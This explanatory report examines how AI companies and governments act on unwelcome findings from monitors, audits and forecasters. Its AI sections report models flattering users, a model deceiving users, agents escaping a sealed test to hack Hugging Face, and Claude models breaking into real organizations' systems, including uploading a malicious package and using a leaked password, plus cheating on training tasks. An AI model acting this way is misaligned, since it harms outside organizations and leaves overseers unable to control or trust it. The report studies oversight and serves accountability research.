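Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI released it anyway because users in trials liked it, but withdrew it within days because it flattered people so heavily. The company admitted it had made the wrong call and said that concerns about behaviour, including deception, would block future launches even when the usage figures looked good. About 17 months later, it blocked a launch over such concerns. The public failure may have helped testers win the argument the second time.

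### A summer of pauses

A finding about GPT-6.1 Astra was one of several that slowed OpenAI in 2026. During a test that summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer. These runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and OpenAI restarted the main one on 28 August.

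On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the first Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. By the September release, it had introduced an alignment test, which checks whether a model does what its developers intend and which a model must pass before staff can use it.

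OpenAI took down an unreleased model that its staff liked using. An employee who posts as roon thought this was a good sign for safety because the company had accepted slower research as a result. The blog thezvi quoted the remark and said it was bad news that such a decision counted as good news.

OpenAI's motives were probably mixed. About a week before the company announced its August slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders warned that the Senate could act against AI developers that didn't slow down, as TechSpot noted. The company had also just suffered a public failure. Together, these facts make the pauses weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a finding that nobody outside the company had heard of, though they don't show that its safety concerns were insincere.

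Monitoring has also led to less dramatic changes. OpenAI told SecurityBrief New Zealand that its internal monitor had found cases people would probably have missed, and that it had used them to improve its safeguards. It conceded that it could not yet measure with confidence how much the monitor missed. In October, after outside testers reported gaps in its monitoring, OpenAI said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

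### How Anthropic changed its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure of its break-in prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

All the runs were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the exercises, so Anthropic could share the blame.

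In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and published a long assessment of why the models had acted as they did. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database.

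The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. If it had attacked only because it believed the targets were fictional, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual computer outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognize the systems as real.

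Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

The new explanation was more damaging than the first because it raised doubts about how Anthropic had trained the model. A company can quickly fix a misconfigured test, but a model whose reasoning leads it to attack strangers is a more serious problem. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release checks had not indicated a problem this severe.

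Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. It found the relevant transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, the non-profit evaluator, which had agreed to investigate. Preparing for an outside inquiry can therefore uncover incidents before the inquiry begins. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. Reading those at one minute each would have taken a person about 77 working years. The search found no other incidents as serious, although Anthropic was relying on its own model to judge the behavior of its models.

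METR's agreement partly addresses that worry. Its investigators can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may give them confidential information. The inquiry was initially set to last eight weeks, and Anthropic said it would allow as much time as METR needed. But Anthropic could refuse an extension, because both sides must agree to one.

Sceptics thought the disclosures were partly marketing, since an AI that can break into companies sounds impressive. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst's joke that Anthropic was boasting of having hacked more victims than OpenAI. The July announcement can be read as marketing, but the September one less easily, because in it Anthropic called the model reckless and withdrew an excuse. Still, Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown of AI development and presented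 the incidents as a reason for one, so the finding was less awkward for its leaders than for those of a company that opposed a slowdown.

### The flags that staff dismissed

*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, contains the least flattering admission. Anthropic trains models on many practice tasks and uses automated monitors to find tasks that a model can pass by cheating. Human reviewers decided what to do about each flagged task. In some cases they wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use.

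This is a small example of an organization keeping a tool but not fully using it. The reviewers may have been overworked, because by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. They may also have been reluctant to remove work that colleagues wanted to keep. Anthropic's account fits the first explanation better, but the company does not say who dismissed the flags or whether those people had a stake in the tasks. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing flags.

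Anthropic acted when the problem grew. In February it threw away three days of training for one model after seeing signs of cheating. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the break-ins.

After the break-ins, Anthropic paused the hacking tests, then restarted them with better isolation and a monitor that can stop a run in progress. An organization that wanted to avoid more bad news might have left them off. Anthropic also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August. Days before OpenAI announced its own slowdown that month, Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were solid enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

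### Closed teams, disputed research and late reports

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024 after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI replied that it was spreading the work across its research groups. In October 2024 it closed a smaller team that advised on preparing for very capable AI. In February 2026 it closed another team, which worked on the company's mission, and called the closure a routine reorganization.

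Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to support responsible development across the company.

No public evidence links these closures to a particular unwelcome finding. OpenAI's first team, like Google's first prediction market, ended after its champions left. If Leike was right about the computing power, though, the team had stopped getting what it needed well before it closed, so the closure date is weak evidence of when leaders lost interest.

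Disputes over research are closer to what Hanson describes. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru objected, and soon afterward said that Google had fired her. Google said that she had resigned and that the paper ignored relevant research. In December 2025 Wired reported that economists had left OpenAI amid complaints that it was reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to jobs. OpenAI said it had broadened its economic research, and an executive told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish papers about problems.

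Court filings describe a clearer case at Meta, although it concerned a social network rather than an AI model. In 2020, Meta's researchers found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says the study's method was flawed. That objection is reasonable, because participants knew they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel better. However, independent economists who paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 also found a small improvement in well-being. Meta could have run a better study, but the filings allege that it called off further work.

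Late safety reports are easier to document than withheld findings. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians then accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting its commitments and had described the first release as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not among its most advanced. Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a safety framework by about three months. It released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before release.

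A company rushing to release a model might publish its report late even if the report contains nothing embarrassing, so these delays are better evidence of haste than of suppression. Customers still lacked the results in the first weeks, when a warning would have been most useful.

The table compares the cases in which there was a specific finding.

| Finding | Who found it | Who might look bad | Company's response | Known cost of the response |
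|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users felt better after a week away, 2020 | Meta's researchers | The whole company | Ended the project | Bad publicity from court filings years later |
| GPT-4o update seemed odd, 2025 | Expert testers, then users | Leaders who approved it | Released it, then withdrew it | Public admission of error |
| Astra might have critical hacking ability, 2026 | OpenAI's tests | Almost nobody | Slowed the release | Extra testing and paused work |
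| Claude broke into real systems, 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Training and testing staff, Irregular | Published it and paused some work | Weeks of paused training, mocking press |
| GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users, 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Product leaders | Cancelled the release | A delay of weeks |

In the three 2026 cases, the company could accept a delay and then continue much the same business. A delay would not have helped Meta if its main product made people unhappy. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that leaders will accept findings that delay them by weeks more readily than findings that threaten the source of their revenue. No AI company has yet published a finding that would require it to give up a successful product permanently.

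### What pushes companies each way

Competition discourages AI companies from acting on safety warnings. Jackson argues that even if OpenAI behaves sensibly, a rival could exploit any resulting delay, and companies that are behind have the most to gain from ignoring a warning. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that clause. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, but a competitor's release could still lead it to relax them.

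OpenAI has not used the clause to explain any of its decisions in 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

Concern for its reputation can push a company either to hide an unwelcome finding or to publish it. TechSpot mocked the "corpo-speak" in Anthropic's admission that its models weren't perfectly aligned. Anthropic still raised about $81 billion on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever, and its shares rose 17% on the first day. The offering might have raised more without the break-ins. But for a company that promotes itself as careful, publishing such a finding may do less harm than having someone else reveal it. In the leader's calculation, that would lower L, the loss from an unwelcome finding, and raise P, the expected penalty for hiding one.

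Disclosure also has legal and political consequences. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, it would require AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the suit cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

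Companies can also be sued for seeming too cautious. In September, chatbot subscribers alleged that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. The two complaints together might lead lawyers to advise executives to say less about risk altogether.

The most serious consequence of disclosure may come from Europe. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, over agents that had escaped tests and hacked other systems. Both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves. Google and Meta have confirmed similar break-ins by their models, but the reported plan names only OpenAI and Anthropic. If detailed disclosure mainly gives investigators a starting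 point, other companies may disclose less. To prevent that, the law would have to penalize hiding an incident more heavily than reporting it.

### What the four laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply mainly to companies that train the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500m. The EU AI Act covers a wider group, and its strictest duties apply to models classed as posing "systemic risk". The table sets out the laws in California, New York and the EU.

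| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Not in the Act, but part of a voluntary code |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
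| Outside audits | None | None | The Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None of its own | Yes, under a general EU law |
| Highest fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

Illinois's law resembles the other two state laws and takes effect at the start of 2027, but from 2028 it will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first state law to require this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

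A company with a turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900m in Europe, compared with $1m for a first violation in New York. If its leaders thought there was a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $90m in Europe and $100,000 in New York. State fines alone are too small to change a large company's decision, although the lawsuit and publicity that came with them might.

California's law requires a company to publish its own safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report when it releases a new advanced model. That should make it harder to repeat the late reports of 2025. However, the law exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and a company might argue that an experimental version qualifies. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes it riskier for executives to give the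 public reassurances that contradict a monitor's findings.

California's duty to report AI incidents is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen models or from a model that is out of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. The published accounts of Anthropic's break-ins mention no injuries or damage on that scale, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide them. This law may therefore not have required Anthropic to report the break-ins, the most embarrassing safety finding it has published.

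Europe's law has a different gap. Its strictest rules apply to models that companies put on the market, and it exempts earlier research and testing. Some lawyers argue that the law therefore doesn't cover the break-ins, which happened during tests. The planned investigations could settle the question.

The whistleblower rules may matter more than the fines. California bars companies from punishing staff who work on serious risks for reporting a substantial danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally and update them every month on what the company is doing in response. Directors and senior officers must receive the reports every quarter, but a report that accuses an officer of wrongdoing can't go to that officer. This addresses the problem created by the mum effect, since an employee can get bad news to the board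 without facing the boss, though the board may still not act on it.

Companies have begun to separate their legal obligations from their voluntary promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI also has an older voluntary policy, which covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently. Voluntary promises can cover dangers that legislators didn't think of, but they are usually easier for a company to weaken than legal requirements.

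### What outsiders don't see

Almost everything above comes from findings that companies chose to publish, had to publish or failed to keep secret. This can make their behaviour look much better than it is. Suppose a company has 100 unwelcome findings, acts on 50 and ignores 50. It publishes 45 of the ones it acted on, because they make it look responsible, and only 5 of the ones it ignored. An outsider who counts the published cases will conclude that the company acts on 90% of its findings, when the true figure is 50%.

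Leaks bias the evidence in the opposite direction, because former employees and reporters have more reason to publicize a warning that a company ignored than one it quietly acted on. The evidence from before 2026 relies heavily on resignations, leaks and court cases, while the 2026 evidence relies more on company announcements, so the apparent improvement may partly reflect this change in sources.

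A newspaper revealed OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Outsiders can't know whether OpenAI would otherwise have announced the cancellation, or how many earlier models with similar results it held back or released. OpenAI seems to have been slower to disclose another finding that month. Jackson reports that it apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

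Anthropic's disclosure is more informative than most because it gave the number of transcripts searched as well as the number of incidents found. Without the first number, readers couldn't tell whether three incidents came from 141,006 runs or 50. Anthropic has also said it will regularly publish findings about its models, under set criteria for what it reports and when. If it follows those criteria, outsiders could start to draw conclusions from months in which it reports nothing.

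## How governments have treated AI audits and independent offices that exposed officials

AI companies' monitors mostly report on how models behave. Governments have used software to accuse officials by name since at least 2012, and they have had auditors and statisticians who embarrass ministers for much longer. The government record therefore includes more closures and dismissals than the companies' record, although the leaders responsible usually gave reasons other than embarrassment.

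### The Chinese system that counties switched off

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal discipline bodies built a system called Zero Trust to search government records for signs of corruption. They tried it in 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area. Chen reported that by early 2019 it had helped catch 8,721 officials for offences such as embezzlement, misuse of public funds and nepotism.

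Zero Trust could compare more than 150 protected databases from central and local government. Suppose a county official approves a village road, a firm owned by the official's brother-in-law wins the contract to build it, and a month later the brother-in-law buys an expensive car. Each record looks ordinary on its own, but Zero Trust mapped each official's family and friends, so it could connect the contract and the car to the official. It then estimated the chance that the transactions were corrupt and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set level. It could also use satellite images to check whether anyone had built the road.

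Discipline inspectors spent many hours labelling suspicious entries from past cases to train the system, and had to check its results before acting on them. Some of the 8,721 officials went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Across China, the party and government had disciplined more than 1.4 million people since 2012. If those cases were spread evenly, about 14,000 would have been in the trial areas, so Zero Trust may have contributed to a large share of the cases there. This is a rough guess, because the areas were poor and remote and may have had fewer officials than average.

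A researcher told Chen that the designers chose such areas to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats, especially the most powerful ones. But by 2019 Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua, all in Hunan province, had switched the system off. An inspector in Ningxiang, also in Hunan, said his agency was one of the few still using it and was under "enormous pressure". The system was still running in Xiushui county in Jiangxi province, but its future was uncertain.

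There were legitimate reasons to switch off Zero Trust. It was usually right, according to one of its researchers, but it was bad at explaining its conclusions. Inspectors can't discipline someone just because a program rates them as probably corrupt, so they had to rebuild the case by hand. Officials also pointed out that no law or regulation authorized a computer to search such sensitive databases. Even an honest official might reasonably object to a program reading their family's bank records.

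But the places that kept the system had these problems too. Whether it survived seems to have depended on who was deciding. Local governments switched it off when it was being used to investigate their own members, while the people who defended it were inspectors whose job was to catch corrupt officials. That fits Hanson's explanation fairly well. However, Chen's sources had built or used the system, and none of the local governments responded to requests for comment. Chen also doesn't report whether any of them closed the system soon after it had exposed someone senior, which would be much stronger evidence.

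### The revival in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the party's top anti-corruption body called for greater use of big data against corruption, and it made a similar call a year later, according to *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026). Local inspectors also began to use ordinary language models. In March 2025, inspectors in the northern city of Suihua used the Chinese model DeepSeek to analyse old-age subsidies and found that three dead people were still receiving them. The case appears in a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, which also reports that DeepSeek identified a bribery network involving 20 shell companies in 72 hours, a job that would have taken three months by hand.

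In February 2026 eight Chinese national agencies published guidelines for using AI in public bidding. The software is supposed to find irregularities in tender documents, look for signs of bid rigging and supervise the committees that choose the winners. Selected provinces and cities have until the end of 2026 to start using it (Zhu, *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding*, 2026), and the target for the whole country is the end of 2027 (BABL AI, *China Issues New Guidelines to Accelerate AI Adoption in Bidding and Tendering*, 2026). The north-eastern province of Liaoning had already announced a similar plan (MLex, *China's Liaoning pushes AI oversight as pro-business environment drive intensifies*, 2026).

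Zhejiang, a rich eastern province, already had a bidding monitor. Reuters reports that inspectors there detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state-owned assets, in January 2025 after AI flagged possible misconduct in the bidding for several public projects. Feng had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of the committees that reviewed tenders. A court sentenced Feng to two and a half years in prison. A local inspector told state television that there were too many tenders for staff to check each one, and that the software gave them leads to follow.

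Shangyu, a district of Zhejiang that spends over 10 billion yuan a year on public construction, took a gentler approach and began by monitoring intermediaries, such as the firms that supervise building sites. Wu and Dong (2026) report in an official provincial newspaper that complaints about misconduct in construction there have stayed below ten a year. Their account is approving, and few complaints could also mean that people don't expect complaining to help.

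The revival makes the legal explanation for Zero Trust's closures less convincing. Yang reports that Chinese scholars were still asking for clearer limits on the use of personal data in January 2026, but the government expanded its use of AI anyway. However, China passed a personal information law in 2021, so the law may be somewhat clearer now. The other innocent explanation is more convincing, because a tool that gives inspectors a lead they can follow is more useful than one that gives them an unexplained probability. This may partly explain the revival.

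### Do leaders only keep tools that expose their subordinates?

One reading of the Chinese record is that leaders keep tools that expose their subordinates and drop tools that expose themselves. This would explain why county leaders switched off Zero Trust, which could search their own families' records, while national leaders, who had little to fear from it, later promoted similar tools. The newer tools also fit this reading, because the people they are known to have exposed are bidders, benefit cheats and fairly junior administrators like Feng.

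The anti-corruption campaign has also reached very senior people. Investigators used data analysis against Li Yong, a former general manager of one of China's largest state oil companies, who received a 14-year sentence in August 2025. The campaign also brought down two former defence ministers, although no evidence suggests that AI was involved. But all of them were Xi Jinping's subordinates. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) describes Xi's programme of "self-revolution" as a way to hold the party accountable without Western-style democracy. Under this programme, the party's leaders decide whom to investigate. No known Chinese tool reports on the national leadership to anyone outside it, so we can't observe whether the leadership would shut one down.

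The reading also doesn't explain why Beijing let the counties switch off Zero Trust. National leaders who value tools that expose their subordinates could have ordered local governments to keep it. Perhaps they needed local officials' cooperation more than the extra cases, or perhaps a research trial in 30 poor areas never got their attention.

### Alice and Rosie

Brazil has had two tools that the officials and legislators they exposed could not easily switch off. One has lasted about ten years, and the other stopped after six.

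Brazil's comptroller-general's office, the federal government's internal auditor, developed a tool called Alice in 2015 to check public tenders. Alice collects tender documents every day, tests them for about 40 types of risk and sends alerts to over 500 users, most of them auditors. In 2023 it analysed 190,923 purchases, and its alerts led to 203 audits covering contracts worth 27 billion reais (roughly $5 billion). These figures come from the OECD's *Robot Alice*, a case study based on information from the comptroller's office.

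The case study also reports that alerts led authorities to suspend or cancel 9.7 billion reais of tenders between 2019 and 2022. Some of that money may still have been spent, because an agency can correct a suspended tender and run it again. The comptroller's office, using its own method, estimated the financial benefit at 1.3 billion reais. In a master's thesis, Menezes (2022) estimated that a different body's use of Alice prevented about 291 million reais of improper spending between 2017 and 2020.

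That other body is the Federal Court of Accounts, or TCU, which audits the government on behalf of Congress. The comptroller's office shared Alice with the court in 2016, the court improved it, and the comptroller's office adopted the improvements two years later. TCU's *Artificial intelligence boosts productivity in the Federal Court of Accounts* says agencies cancelled or reissued many tenders after the court's auditors received alerts. In 2025 six state and municipal audit courts and two TCU departments tested a newer version, according to SAI Brazil's *ALICE 360 V2.0* (2025). One department reported finishing four investigations in three hours, up from one.

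Alice has therefore outlasted three changes of president. The court's independence may have helped it keep Alice, since its members can stay until retirement age. But Alice also survived at the comptroller's office, whose head is a minister chosen by the president. Neither body's leaders had much to fear, because the alerts are about other agencies' purchases. Those agencies also had less to fear than they might have, because Alice's speed often lets them correct a tender before it has wasted any money. A preventive audit with Alice takes about eight days, compared with over 400 for a traditional one.

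The comptroller's office describes mostly technical obstacles. The government's own procurement website had a test to block automated visitors, so the office at first paid people to get past it. Auditors used their own computers until they got permission to install the software they needed. Some later complained that alerts were filling their inboxes and that they didn't have enough staff to check them all. A tool that sends far more alerts than auditors can check can be kept but go unused, even if nobody wants to suppress it.

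Three friends outside government created the bot Rosie in 2016 to look for suspicious expense claims by members of Brazil's lower house. *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption* (Odilla and Veloso, 2024) is based on interviews with 18 people involved in the project. The project raised about 80,000 reais from 1,286 donors, enough to pay a team of eight for three months. In January 2017, volunteers spent five days checking Rosie's results, then questioned 971 expense claims and received only 62 answers. The department that handled the claims was short of staff and told the volunteers to contact the politicians directly.

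The volunteers then went to the audit court and prosecutors, and learned that the authorities would not open a case over losses below 10,000 or 76,000 reais, depending on the type of case. The volunteers saw this as permission to steal small amounts, though the thresholds make sense if an investigation costs more than it could recover. In the World Bank's *Rosie the Robot*, two of the project's leaders put the cost of taking a politician to court at over $15,000. One legislator had claimed 727 reais, about $200, for 13 meals on the same day, and repaid the money in 2016 after the project noticed the claim.

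One of the founders made Rosie post its findings on Twitter with the politicians' names. Several politicians responded, and some repaid money they had wrongly claimed. But Twitter's rules stopped the bot from tagging politicians, people lost interest, and politicians mostly stopped replying. The founders handed the project to a larger charity in 2018 and left. The charity didn't treat Rosie as a priority, and by July 2021 monthly donations covered only 62% of the 4,500-real target. Rosie posted for the last time on 10 November 2022. Nobody has established why it stopped, although a volunteer had fixed a memory problem after a similar failure the year before.

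OPS is another volunteer project that checks legislators' expenses, but its founder stayed and even sold an apartment to show commitment to it. OPS was still active in 2023 and says its work has led politicians to repay 6.22 million reais. With only two projects to compare, we can't be sure that the founder's staying made the difference, but Google's first prediction market followed a similar pattern.

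| Tool | Who ran it | Who might look bad | Could those people switch it off? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Trust | Party discipline inspectors | Local officials and their families | Yes, in at least three places | Several local governments dropped it by 2019 |
| Zhejiang's bidding monitor | Provincial authorities | Bidders, reviewers and administrators | Apparently not | In use, with similar tools planned nationwide |
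| Alice | Comptroller's office and audit court | Procurement staff in other agencies | No | In use after about ten years |
| Rosie | Volunteers, then a charity | Legislators | No | Silent since November 2022 |

Legislators could ignore Rosie with almost no consequences, so they didn't need to switch it off. Alice's users had salaries, access to government data and the power to open an audit.

### Whether independent budget forecasters are more honest

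Governments also employ people to produce numbers that can embarrass ministers, and many have passed laws to protect those people. Budget forecasts are a good place to look for the effect of such laws, because many countries publish forecasts that anyone can later compare with what happened.

A finance minister who wants to cut taxes without appearing to increase the deficit can forecast faster growth. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, found that when growth exceeds its forecast by one percentage point, the budget balance exceeds its forecast by about half a percent of GDP. In an economy of $1 trillion, raising the growth forecast by two points would lower the forecast deficit by about $10 billion.

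Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balances by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The American and British three-year forecasts were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of the countries' average deficits, so in effect both governments kept forecasting that the deficit would be gone in three years.

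Some of this may be innocent, because a budget forecast can also be a target, and a government that meant to cut spending may later give in to pressure. But the forecasts of economic growth, which governments control much less, were also too high, by 0.4 points one year ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead.

A rule against large deficits made the forecasts worse. Forecasts by euro countries, which are supposed to keep their deficits under 3% of GDP, were even more optimistic than those by other countries. Frankel concludes that their leaders met the target by changing the forecast instead of the policy. Leaders who are forced to act on a forecast may therefore pressure the forecasters.

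Chile seems to have avoided the problem. Since 2000, panels of outside experts have estimated the two numbers that matter most to its budget rule, the economy's long-run output and the price of copper over the next ten years. Its official forecasts had no optimistic bias, and growth one year ahead was 0.8 percentage points higher than forecast. However, copper prices rose sharply in those years, which would have made many honest forecasts look too cautious. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa also avoided optimistic budget forecasts on average, so panels like Chile's are not the only way to avoid them.

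Frankel and Schreger (2013) found that forecasts were less biased in euro countries that had created an independent institution to make them. This is better evidence than one country's experience, but governments that already wanted honest forecasts may have been more willing to create such an institution. Frankel cites a study in which the US Congressional Budget Office forecast growth, inflation and unemployment more accurately than the White House.

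### Why some budget offices lasted and Hungary's did not

Independence can help an office forecast more honestly without protecting it from the government. Hungary created a fiscal council in 2008, during a financial crisis, and gave its members nine-year terms and a staff of analysts. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010, and the council criticized the new government's budget plans. By the end of that year, parliament had removed the council's funding and staff, and the members' terms had ended after less than two years.

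The government replaced the council instead of abolishing it. The new one has three members: the governor of the central bank, the head of the state audit office and a chair appointed by the country's president. It has more formal power than the old one, because since 2012 parliament has needed its consent to pass a budget while public debt exceeds half of GDP. But by 2013 a former member of parliament from Orbán's party ran the audit office, and Orbán's former economy minister ran the central bank. The new council also began without analysts, so it could block a budget but would have trouble showing that the budget's numbers were wrong.

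The Congressional Budget Office has lasted since the 1970s with fairly weak legal protection. Either house of Congress can remove its director by a simple vote. In 2017 it estimated that Republican plans to replace Barack Obama's health law would leave over 20 million more people without insurance, and some Republicans proposed eliminating 89 of its jobs. The Republican-controlled House rejected the proposal. One likely reason is that the office works for Congress and mostly checks the president's figures. Members of the majority also know that they will one day be in the minority and will then want someone to check the other side's figures.

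The Dutch planning bureau, CPB, dates from 1945. It is formally part of the economics ministry, so it has survived more because of custom than because of legal separation. Since 1986 it has calculated the effects of parties' election promises at their request. A government that closed it would annoy its rivals and deprive its own party of a way to show that its promises add up.

In September 2022, Liz Truss's government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, which had offered to prepare one. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, the Bank of England had to support the bond market, and Truss resigned within weeks. Investors disliked both the tax cuts and the missing forecast, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from avoiding scrutiny. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that lets the office publish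 its own assessment if a government again announces such large measures without a forecast.

### The American dismissals of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed several officials whose jobs involved delivering unwelcome facts. The table lists the main cases.

| Who | What came before | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 17 inspectors general, January | A change of president | "Changing priorities" | A judge found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reverse them |
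| Inspector general of the aid agency USAID, February | A report that staff cuts had damaged oversight of $8.2 billion of aid | None | The administration closed most of the agency |
| Two heads of the National Intelligence Council, May | An assessment that contradicted the president on Venezuela | Politicized intelligence | The council moved into the intelligence director's headquarters |
| Head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, August | An early report that strikes on Iran had done limited damage | Loss of confidence | The deputy took over temporarily |
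| Head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, August | A weak jobs report | The figures were "rigged" | The Senate confirmed a career economist a year later |

The January dismissals are weaker evidence for Hanson's explanation than they may look. Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside government departments. The president removed them four days after taking office, before they could have reported on the new administration. He said such dismissals were common. Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general when he became president in 1981, and later rehired some. But a leader can remove inspectors to prevent future findings as well as to punish past ones.

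The law gave them little protection. It requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. The law had therefore added very little to P in the leader's calculation.

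The offices have continued to operate. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs was one of those dismissed, and that office was using a chatbot to help with its inspections in 2026. Its new head had been an adviser to the department's secretary. A tool can therefore stay in use after an office loses its independent head, but we can't tell from the number of audits whether the new head avoids audits that would embarrass officials.

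The timing of the other dismissals fits Hanson's explanation better. The USAID inspector general was dismissed one day after the critical report. The administration had relied on the claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang to deport people, but the National Intelligence Council concluded that the government probably wasn't directing it. Before the dismissals at the council, an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, asked for changes to the council's assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. Gabbard's office said it was ending the political use of intelligence.

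The Defense Intelligence Agency's case is less clear. Its early report suggested that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while the president said the strikes had destroyed it. The agency had low confidence in the report, and the CIA later said the damage would take years to repair. If the report was wrong, it wasn't an unwelcome finding in the sense used here, and a leader could have honest reasons to lose confidence in the agency. Even so, leaders who punish people for preliminary estimates will tend to get fewer of them.

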